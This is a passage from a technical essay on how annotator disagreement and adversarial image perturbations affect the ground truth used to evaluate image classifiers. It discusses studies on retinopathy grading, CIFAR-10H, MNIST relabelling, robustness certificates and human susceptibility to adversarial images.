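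The better standard also changed what the team learned about its networks. When they enlarged the input images from 299 to 779 pixels across, a microaneurysm went from at most one pixel to about seven. AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 1% against the majority vote. This is probably because 58 of the 125 images graded mild by consensus had been graded disease-free by majority vote, so a network that learned to detect small lesions would have lost credit for finding them.

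Adjudication has limits as a source of ground truth. The three specialists were scored against a standard they had helped to set, which probably inflated their individual scores. They never discussed a case that all three had missed in the same way. Discussion can improve how people read a photograph, but it cannot add information that the photograph lacks. For swelling at the centre of the retina, the specialists relied on visible deposits, because a proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic images or another kind of scan.

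### Choosing one label

Majority vote is the simplest remedy. It works well if annotators are about equally reliable, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. Three such annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, however, the figure stays at 80%, even if more annotators like them are added. On the roadside photograph, majority vote gives "shadow" and discards the other reading, so a classifier that detects a real pedestrian is marked wrong.

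The Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, drops the assumption that annotators are equally reliable. It estimates their error rates and the true labels together, in a loop:

1. Use the vote shares on each image as a first guess at its true label.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every image, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
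4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If πⱼ is how common label j is, and θₐ(j, y) is the probability that annotator a answers y when the truth is j, then

P(truth = j | all answers) ∝ πⱼ × ∏ₐ θₐ(j, yₐ).

This can favour the minority's answer. Suppose that one in ten such photographs contains a pedestrian. The eight people who said "shadow" usually detect half of the pedestrians and raise false alarms on 5% of the other images. The two who said "pedestrian" usually detect 95% and raise false alarms on 1%. The formula then gives an 86% probability that the patch is a pedestrian. If those two were only as accurate as the other eight, the probability would be 6%.

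The model must estimate each annotator's reliability without access to the true labels. It treats annotators' errors as independent given the true label. If most people miss the same dark figures, the model may estimate that the figures were absent and that the two annotators who saw them raise too many false alarms. It will then give those two less weight, and the dangerous reading will get even less support than in a simple vote.

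Shared errors of this kind occurred in Galaxy Zoo, a project in which nearly 100,000 volunteers classified galaxies. The organisers gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the majority. But as Sucar and colleagues explain, small, faint or distant spiral galaxies look elliptical because their arms don't show, so volunteers tend to agree on the wrong answer. The organisers corrected for this by using distance measurements and assuming that galaxies of the same size and brightness have the same mix of shapes at every distance in the survey. Reweighting volunteers could not have replaced this correction, because it relied on information from outside the votes.

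### Scoring against the label distribution

Another option is to keep the whole label distribution and ask the classifier for probabilities instead of one answer. A scoring rule then measures how far the classifier's probabilities q are from the human shares p. Two common rules are cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, and the Brier score, which for two categories can be written as (p − q)². Both reward a classifier most for reporting exactly the human shares, but they treat a neglected minority very differently. For the roadside photograph, where p = 0.2 for "pedestrian", the scores are as follows (lower is better):

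| Classifier's probability for "pedestrian" | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.86 |

Cross-entropy heavily penalises a classifier that has almost ruled out a pedestrian, while the Brier score barely penalises it. Both give the worst score to the classifier that is 90% sure of a pedestrian, even if one is there. Scoring against the distribution of annotators' judgements therefore rewards a classifier for giving the possibility of a pedestrian the same weight that annotators gave it, which assumes that their degree of doubt is right.

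Training on label distributions may still help a classifier find the single right answer. Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on CIFAR-10H images, once with ordinary labels and once with label distributions. Using distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, scored against ordinary labels. On a set of less typical pictures, such as gazelles standing in for deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones. The paper reports better resistance to adversarial attacks as well.

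In a second experiment, networks already trained on CIFAR-10 were trained further on different kinds of label. For one network, VGG, cross-entropy with the human answers was 0.54 after further training on single labels. It fell to 0.42 with an average distribution for each category and to 0.34 with each image's own distribution, so the information about individual images mattered. When scored against the original single labels, though, most of the networks trained on distributions did slightly worse than those trained further on single labels. Training on people's uncertainty therefore seems to help a network handle unfamiliar images, but the gains in accuracy are modest.

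In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) chose the scoring method for each question by how well annotators agreed on it. They tested AI models on five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed. For questions with high agreement, such as whether a post was political, the researchers used the majority vote as ground truth. For questions with lower agreement, they scored the models on how closely they matched the distribution of labels. The scoring method affected how the models compared. Two related models, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, did about equally well on the high-agreement questions, but on whether a post was intolerant, the smaller model had a better Brier score (0.17 against 0.31).

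The method suits questions of taste, but it's risky as a general rule for safety. Intolerance was the most obviously harmful property on the list. Because annotators had low agreement on it, a model is scored on how well it reproduces their split in opinion, and nobody checks whether the model detects the harmful posts.

### Accepting a set of labels

When annotators disagree, a tester can extend multi-label accuracy by accepting any label that enough of them chose. If S(x) is the set of acceptable labels for image x and f(x) is the classifier's label, the classifier passes when f(x) ∈ S(x). This rule suits photographs of several objects, but it works badly when the labels are conflicting interpretations and at most one can be true.

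For the roadside photograph, a rule that accepts any label with at least 20% of the votes accepts both "shadow" and "pedestrian". This improves on majority vote because a classifier that answers "pedestrian" no longer loses credit, but a classifier that misses the pedestrian doesn't lose credit either. With a threshold of 25%, the rule no longer accepts "pedestrian".

A safety tester could reverse the requirement and have the classifier return a set that contains every reading in S(x). The set would then have to include "pedestrian". A classifier that always returned every category would pass this test, so the tester would also have to limit the size of the sets.

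### Treating the ground truth as uncertain

With few annotators, the label distribution is only an estimate. Stutz and colleagues addressed this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), using skin conditions for which dermatologists had written ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They used a statistical model to turn the lists into many plausible versions of the ground truth, then averaged the classifier's score over all of them. They found that classifiers looked better than the evidence justified under the usual method, which combines the lists into one label and treats it as certain.

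In a simplified example, two dermatologists call a mark benign and a third calls it melanoma. If every possible split among dermatologists was equally likely beforehand, there is a 31% chance that most dermatologists would say melanoma. A classifier that answers "benign" therefore gets 0.69 points instead of 1. If 20 out of 30 dermatologists had said benign, that chance would be about 4%, and the classifier would get 0.96.

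The minority diagnosis therefore affects the score most when few experts have voted. This is sensible, because that is when it is most likely to become the majority view. Its influence fades as more experts vote, even if a third of them still diagnose melanoma. The method accounts for uncertainty about what experts would say, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

### Setting a cost for each image

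Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep the majority label but charge less for mistakes on images that divide people. For a yes-or-no question, they define

Δ = log[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)].

The sign of Δ gives the label, and its size gives the cost of a mistake. With ten annotators, the cost is 2.40 for a unanimous vote, 1.10 for an eight-to-two vote and zero for an even split. The normalised excess cost is the total cost of the classifier's mistakes divided by the total cost of getting every image wrong.

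One test used 8,040 barn-camera images of turkeys, which several annotators had checked for injuries. A classifier with an error rate of 6.7% had a normalised excess cost of 4.2%, so its mistakes were more often on images the annotators disagreed about. This difference is useful to know because failing on obvious injuries is a worse problem than failing on doubtful ones. Using the costs in training brought no consistent benefit. Human votes were also hard to replace with AI. On a sample of turkey images, costs based on a language model's confidence ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with costs based on human votes.

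The formula gives perverse results for the roadside photograph. Because the majority label is "shadow", a classifier that answers "pedestrian" gets a penalty of 1.10, while one that answers "shadow" gets none, even if a pedestrian is there. The formula measures how clear the answer was to people, not how much harm a mistake would do. Kang and Mussmann suggest using external costs, such as legal liability, where they exist. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for a shadow, and the 20% vote share is roughly the probability that a pedestrian is there, then driving on has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for braking. Braking is then clearly the better choice, even though only two of the ten votes were for "pedestrian".

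Kang and Mussmann's results suggest a similar problem with rare classes. On a dataset of mostly non-toxic online comments, they compared the new measure with F₂, a score that emphasises catching the rarer class. The two rankings of classifiers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The rarer class tended to contain more of the divisive examples, so a classifier could miss many of them with little effect on its score under the new measure. Kang and Mussmann also warn that developers could excuse poor performance on cases that affect groups with few members among the annotators by calling those cases ambiguous. They recommend checking whether low agreement is concentrated in particular groups.

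### When is there a single true label?

Most of these remedies assume either that one label is true or that the spread of opinion is the thing to match. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical way to choose between the two. They start from models of measurement error in psychology and survey research. On a numerical scale of how far a person leans towards an answer, they write

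answer = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label of item j, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the lasting tendency of annotator i, and σᵢⱼₜ is the noise on one occasion t, such as tiredness. If people can validly read the same item in different ways, μⱼ becomes μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is annotator i's own stable interpretation.

One way to find out why annotators disagree is to have them judge whether one another's labels are valid. If approval depends mainly on the item, some items are hard for everyone, and a single truth is plausible. If it depends mainly on who gave the label and which pairs of people tend to approve each other's answers, people probably interpret the items differently.

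Chew and colleagues tried this on text rather than images. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another in 500 cases, then judged the pooled answers two months later. The estimated variance was 1.16 for the judges, 0.94 for the items, 0.23 for particular pairs of people and 0.02 for the labellers. They conclude that a separate truth for each person describes the task better than a single shared one.

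The numbers don't support this conclusion very well. By the paper's criterion, the variances for labellers and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are much smaller. The large variance for judges may only mean that some people are stricter than others, which can happen even when there is a single right answer. The estimate also comes from only four people. A mixture of shared difficulty and personal interpretation, which the paper allows for, fits the results better.

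Patterns of agreement among annotators cannot show whether a question has a correct answer. Retinal specialists and general ophthalmologists may disagree consistently because one group sees lesions that the other misses, even though there is a correct answer about whether each lesion is present. Chew and colleagues accept that differences in expertise can produce the same statistical pattern as differences in interpretation.

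It is therefore better to first ask what could settle the disagreement. A second camera or the next frame of video might settle it for the roadside photograph, so there is a single true label even if nobody can read it from this picture. No such evidence could settle it for a borderline drawing, so the drawing's label distribution is the most accurate description available. The statistical test is still useful after that, because it helps to show whether to spend money on clearer images, better instructions or different annotators.

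### Does keeping disagreement excuse bad annotation?

Critics can object that label distributions hide poor annotation. A team that gives vague instructions to tired workers will get scattered answers, and can then publish the scatter as natural human variation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes circular reasoning that makes this easy. Researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. For a task such as telling cats from dogs, they expect more of the disagreement to come from errors and poor images.

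The retinopathy study supports the objection, because the specialists resolved many of their disagreements when they looked again and clarified their definitions. If the team had kept the first votes as the final standard, it would have recorded oversights and loose definitions as uncertainty about the disease.

Defenders of keeping individual votes reply that they can still reject some of them. Gruber and colleagues distinguish plausible variation from annotation error, and discuss a method by Weber-Genzel and colleagues for telling them apart. Annotators explain each answer, then later judge whether the answers and explanations make sense. An answer that its own author rejects is probably an error, while one that its author still accepts may be a legitimate reading. Individual votes are also needed to estimate an annotator's error rate or to notice that one specialist out of three saw a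 lesion.

This reply justifies keeping the votes, but not scoring a classifier against a distribution that nobody has checked. Where the question has a factual answer, the team should first fix the instructions, consult experts and look for better images, and treat only the remaining disagreement as uncertainty. Even a single vote for a dangerous reading should prompt a second look. The team may need to re-examine only a few images if it chooses them carefully. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 (about 0.22%) of the roughly 1.67 million images with which they developed their network, and report that this small set substantially improved its performance.

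## Do small changes to an image leave its human label unchanged?

Robustness tests rely on the assumption that no change within the bound ε would alter what people say an image shows. Several researchers have tested this assumption by showing people altered images, and found that some of the labels copied from the originals were wrong.

### Two ways to fail

If the bound ε is too large, a classifier can make a kind of mistake that improves its score on the test. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this mistake from the familiar kind. Both start with an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x), where O is the oracle. Someone then changes x to x*, staying within ε.

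- In a sensitivity error, the classifier changes its answer although the right label is still the same: f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- In an invariance error, the classifier keeps its answer, f(x*) = f(x), but the right label has changed to another category: O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained for robustness still classify the image as a 3. Robust accuracy counts this as correct because the tester's label is still 3.

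For each image with label y, there is a smallest change that gives it a different right label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

If the tester sets ε above ε*(x), the classifier can pass only by making an invariance error. With ε below ε*(x), the copied labels are correct, but the test omits larger changes that people would find irrelevant. For example, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is the largest change a pixel can undergo, but people still read the same digit.

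A single ε could avoid both problems only if the distance were aligned with the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues define this to mean that, for any image x, every image with the same label is closer to x than every image with a different label. Simple distances between pixel values do not come close to meeting this condition. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one by replacing the bird with a pineapple and the other by adding random noise that people cannot see. Both copies are the same pixel distance from the original, but only the noisy one would still be labelled a goldfinch.

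### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to test how often label-changing alterations fit within published bounds, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust classifiers. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, their software searched for a similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then blended the test digit towards this target as far as the bound ε allowed. A second attack was designed to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount. When it succeeded, it changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound.

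Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. People were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, which suggests they were paying attention.

| Allowed change | Automated attack succeeded | Handmade change succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few pixels, any amount | 55% | not reported |

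At ε = 0.4, the software failed to change the human label of most digits, while a person with an image editor succeeded on nearly nine in ten. An automated search that finds no label-changing alteration is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

The researchers then tested classifiers on the altered digits that people had relabelled. In the next table, robust accuracy is the usual score against the original labels, and agreement is the share of relabelled digits to which the classifier gave the new label people chose. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences by another team, and the last network in the table was trained on digits altered by up to ε = 0.3.

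| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| Trained on altered digits | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

At ε = 0.3, the classifiers with the best robust accuracy never agreed with people. People relabelled only about 21 digits at that bound, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one on both attacks. Even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 were more prone to invariance errors than an undefended network.

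A mathematical proof of robustness did not make a network agree with people on these images. Zhang and colleagues had proved that their network gives the original label to at least 87% of MNIST test digits under every change up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that bound, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but agreed with people on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as a random guess would. The proof is correct, but it covers only whether the network keeps its label, and people had changed theirs on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. A classifier that never changed its answer would therefore score about the same.

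The network may be right to ignore the change. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and a change of at most 0.4 leaves every black pixel below 0.5 and every white one above it, so rounding each pixel to black or white would almost exactly recover the original. If a fraudster has tampered with the scan of a cheque, the bank wants the digit that the customer wrote.

This defence doesn't work for the attack that completely changes a few pixels. The resulting image could just as well be a 5 that somebody really wrote, and a classifier that labels it "3" would be wrong. The defended classifiers also did worse than the undefended network against this attack.

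### Why ordinary tests miss invariance errors

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial dataset to explain how a classifier can score well while ignoring the feature that determines the label. That feature, x₁, is −½ or +½, and its sign is the correct label. A second feature, x₂, is −1 or +1. It is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world, but the people who collected and cleaned the dataset left out the unusual cases, so x₂ matches the label in, say, 95% of the remaining examples.

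A classifier that uses only x₂ is about 95% accurate. Its robust accuracy is also about 95% for changes up to ε = 0.99, because x₂ has to move by 1 before its sign can change. But moving x₁ by slightly more than ½ reverses the correct label, so an attacker can make this classifier wrong on every example it used to get right, without lowering its robust accuracy.

MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. The number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that dataset, and changes of 0.4 don't disturb it, but a thinly drawn 8 with few bright pixels is still an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks also trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

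### The standard bound on small photographs

Bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, and testers generally assume that changes this small don't change the label a person would give. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the most robust network they could train. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. About 630 of these errors don't depend on the attack, because the network misclassified 6.32% of the unaltered images.

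GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog that the originals clearly lacked. The other invalid images no longer showed a clear object.

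Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. That implies an average of about 64% on the 2,629 images that people actually judged. The attack doesn't explain all of their mistakes. Accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones, so people must have got roughly 11–15% of the small, blurry originals wrong too.

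### Correcting the score

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy by nearly 6 points:

7,371 / 10,000 = 73.7%

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.5%

The corrected figure is probably too high. It counts all 7,371 correctly classified images as valid, but the judges looked only at images that the network got wrong. They could therefore find cases where people and the network both changed their answers, but not invariance errors, where people would change their answer and the network wouldn't. If 500 of the 7,371 images had an altered version within the bound that produced an invariance error, the score would be 6,871 / 9,273 = 74.1%.

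The correction also assumes that the network had no genuine weakness on the 727 excluded images. AutoAttack looks for any version of an image that the network labels differently from the original, without checking how people would label it. It may have produced an invalid version when a valid one would also have fooled the network. If that were true of all 727 images, they would count as failures again, and the score would return to 73.7%.

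The human study also had only three judges, all members of the research team who already knew the dataset, so the count of 727 could change with different judges. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and put some of the images in an online quiz. A larger study should also include images that the network classified correctly, altered by people trying to change the label.

Some further evidence suggests that small changes can alter human labels. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, though that is three times the usual bound. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two images altered within 8/255. When Fort showed them to a lecture audience, most people called a house a road and consistently took a view of the sea for a mountain,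 as his classifier had. The audience had only a few answers to choose from, and two selected images are too few to estimate how common the effect is. Controlled experiments provide better evidence on whether subtle changes bias people.

Fort's note also gives a good reason to look at altered images before trusting a test. Another team had reported that they reduced his classifier's robust accuracy to almost zero. Their program ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up to 160/255. The team accepted that this was a mistake. In the example Fort prints, the change is 83/255 and plainly visible.

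### How good are the best scores now?

The network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. A modified version called MeanSparse gets 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the original network first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls MeanSparse the most robust because he uses only AutoAttack. The 98 robust models he lists average 53.44%.

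These networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. MeanSparse gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel finds that robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or similar design.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how much computing power developers use. With current methods, reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors used to train large AI models. They see their human result of 90.46% as support for this limit. The match is suggestive, but the human figure comes from images made to fool one network, and people might do better or worse on images made to fool another.

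The study implies its own limit on robust accuracy, because about 280 test images have a version within 8/255 that most of the judges put in another category. A network with robust accuracy above 97.2% would have to give the original label to at least some of those versions. If the judges were right, these would be invariance errors that raised the network's score.

The problem probably affects training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like something between a horse and a dog after the weaker attack they used to make training images. Its label was still "horse". A network that trains on enough images like this could learn to ignore changes that people notice.

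### Can other classifiers stand in for people?

Formal verification software also outputs altered images, called counterexamples, on which a network changes its answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues asked how often people would accept the network's new answer as correct. They let the oracle O return a set of acceptable labels, and call a counterexample x′ a false positive if the network's answer f(x′) is in that set, i.e. f(x′) ∈ O(x′). In one case, a network changed its answer from 0 to 6 on a digit that looks like either.

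Having people judge every counterexample would have taken too long, so the researchers used a group of other classifiers in place of the oracle. For MNIST, they used nine classifiers and accepted a label if at least three chose it. For CIFAR-10, they used thirteen and required four votes. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the threshold.

They then checked the group's verdicts by hand for one network on each dataset. On MNIST, at ε = 0.03, the counts were as follows:

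| | False positive by hand | Real error by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive according to the classifiers | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Real error according to the classifiers | 44 | 603 | 647 |
| Total | 79 | 616 | 695 |

Judged by hand, 79 of the 695 counterexamples (11.4%) were false positives. (Afzal and colleagues give 12.86% in the text, which doesn't match their counts.) The substitute judges classified only 6.9% as false positives, missing 44 of the 79 and wrongly including 13 real errors. The second kind of mistake is worse for safety, because a developer would then ignore real errors.

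The group's verdict was right for 638 counterexamples, or 92%, but calling every counterexample a real error would have been right 89% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the group was right 95% of the time, compared with 94% for that simple rule, and recognised only 8 of the 35 false positives.

GPT-4 was also a poor substitute for people in the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues. It gave the original label for 44% of the attacked images, while people averaged about 64%. Relying on it alone would have made many more images look invalid. The study used an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, and newer models may do better. Researchers would still have to compare them with people on altered images, since a model that labels ordinary photographs well may not label altered ones well.

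Unlike the digits that Tramèr and colleagues made, these false positives arose because the original image had been given a single label. A change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, and the 0 that became a 6 had looked like both digits before the change. Afzal and colleagues therefore set the verifier to search only for answers outside the set of labels that the substitute judges had given the unaltered digit. False positives, counted by hand, then fell to 22 of 682, or 3.2%.

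They conclude that a network can fail ordinary verification even though experts would consider it trustworthy. Their figures support this for a few images, but not for the network as a whole. Accepting several labels raised the number of digits with a proof of robustness from 294 to 307, out of 993. The verifier still found real errors for 660 digits.

### Would a better distance solve the problem?

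Researchers can also keep the judge and replace the distance. A learned perceptual distance typically compares two images by the values a neural network computes from them, often adjusted to fit people's judgements of which images look alike. Such a distance could rate a shifted digit as close to the original and a 3 turned into a 5 as far away. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building any distance aligned with the oracle, including a learned one, is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

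The proof starts with an aligned distance and one correctly labelled example from each category. A new image x gets the label of the nearest example. Alignment means that x is nearer to the example from its own category than to any of the others, so this label is always correct. For digits, ten labelled examples would be enough to classify every image correctly.

Conversely, a perfect classifier lets us define an aligned distance between two images, equal to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is useless for testing, since anyone who had the perfect classifier wouldn't need the test.

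The result rules out a perfect distance, but a better one could still exist. Alignment requires every 3 to be closer to every other 3 than to any 5, which is stricter than a robustness test needs. The test only requires that no image within ε of the original has a different label. A learned distance could meet this requirement for more images than a pixel distance does, while also covering harmless changes such as small shifts.

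A learned distance is still likely to fail in two ways. First, even a distance that perfectly matched people's sense of similarity would not match their categories. A husky looks more like a wolf than like a chihuahua, although only the husky and the chihuahua are dogs. Second, a learned distance relies on a neural network, so an attacker can search for images to which it wrongly assigns a small distance. A learned distance may reduce the problem, but people would still have to check those images.

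### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives the same answer to every image within ε of x. Those answers are all correct only if f(x) = O(x) and ε < ε*(x). The first condition depends on the label of the original image. The second depends on how people would label the altered images, which no calculation on the network can establish. If both hold, a certificate is better evidence than any attack, because it covers every image within the bound, not only those a search tried.

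The second condition clearly holds for a change as small as the one to the panda photograph. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, it fails for most digits. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it probably holds for most images, but the evidence comes mainly from three people. A certificate also covers only one specified kind of change. Shifting a digit by one pixel usually exceeds a bound of 0.4, so the classifier may still misread the shifted digit.

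A single altered image within the bound ε that people clearly relabel proves that ε is too large for the original image. Failing to make such an image doesn't prove that ε is small enough, though the failure is stronger evidence if people tried by hand. Developers who want a certificate to count as evidence of safety should therefore have people try to make such images by hand from a sample of test images, and publish their success rate next to the certified accuracy. For the certified MNIST network, the two figures would have been 87% and 88%.

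## Can people be misled by the same altered images as networks?

If the right label for an image is whatever people say it shows, then an altered photograph of a cat that people call a dog is now a picture of a dog, and nobody has been misled. To say that the alteration misled people, we need a right answer from another source. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used the human label of the unaltered photograph. They counted any other answer as a mistake, assuming that their alterations were too small to change what the image really showed.

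### A glance at altered photographs

The usual attacks need access to a network's internal settings, which nobody has for a brain. However, an image altered to fool one network often fools others too, particularly if the attacker designs it to fool several at once. Elsayed and colleagues therefore altered their images to fool ten networks at once. They added a layer in front of each network that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the alterations would depend less on detail that people can't see. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 of the 255 steps between black and white (ε = 32). The changes were visible, but the researchers judged that an unhurried viewer would still recognise the original object.

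Thirty-eight people viewed images for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Each image was followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further visual processing. Participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The short exposure caused mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence from the alterations could show up as a change in the error rate. It also left the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

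Visible noise can make any photograph harder to recognise, so extra mistakes alone would prove little. As a control, the researchers flipped each pattern upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern changes pixel values by the same amounts but no longer lines up with the parts of the object it was designed to alter. It changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright pattern fooled them 57–89% of the time. If only the noise affected people, they would make about as many mistakes with either version. They made more with the upright one, though the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and was borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

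Another test offered only two answers, both wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", this time with ε = 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, participants chose the intended wrong answer more than half the time. A general loss of detail can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

All seven researchers later wrote *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) with four others. Its first experiment matches the earlier study in ε, total number of participants (38) and number of participants for each pair of categories. It almost certainly reports the same data, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Veerabadran and colleagues estimate that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher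 with the upright alterations than with the flipped ones.

They also repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, with about 50 new participants. The error rate was 13.5% for upright alterations and 8.9% for flipped ones, so some of the difference remained. This may be because the upright patterns covered features that distinguish cats from dogs, while the flipped patterns left them visible. Elsayed and colleagues had been confident that their alterations did not change the true class, but their main evidence was that readers could check the printed examples themselves.

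Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people resist these alterations better when they have time. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust, or unhurried people may be just as vulnerable to other alterations that researchers cannot find using networks without feedback.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) studied whether people can predict how a network will label an image. Most of their experiments used fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. For instance, a network labelled a round golden blob "bagel". About 200 online participants per experiment (400 in one) had to guess which label a machine had given. In one version, they were instead asked "What is this?" and picked from the same 48 labels.

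Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was between 81% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Images and answers offered | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
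|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 images to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 digits other than the original | 89% | 16% | 11% |
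| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The first column of percentages is easy to misread because many people would count as above chance by guessing blindly. With 48 images and 48 labels, a blind guesser would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Of people who guess blindly, 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so this method would put about 45% of them above chance. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half or more of the images.

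Dujmović and colleagues then tested how far the agreement depended on the alternative labels. They showed participants ten of the fooling images with four labels for each, so chance agreement was 25%. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the researchers chose alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano". The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet categories available.

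People's agreement with the network also depended on which image they saw. The researchers took several fooling images that the network had given the same label and had people pick the ones most and least like the named object. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar. For static-like images that the team generated itself, agreement was at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better. When the alternative labels were similar-looking objects, people chose the networks' label less often than chance, even for images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike.

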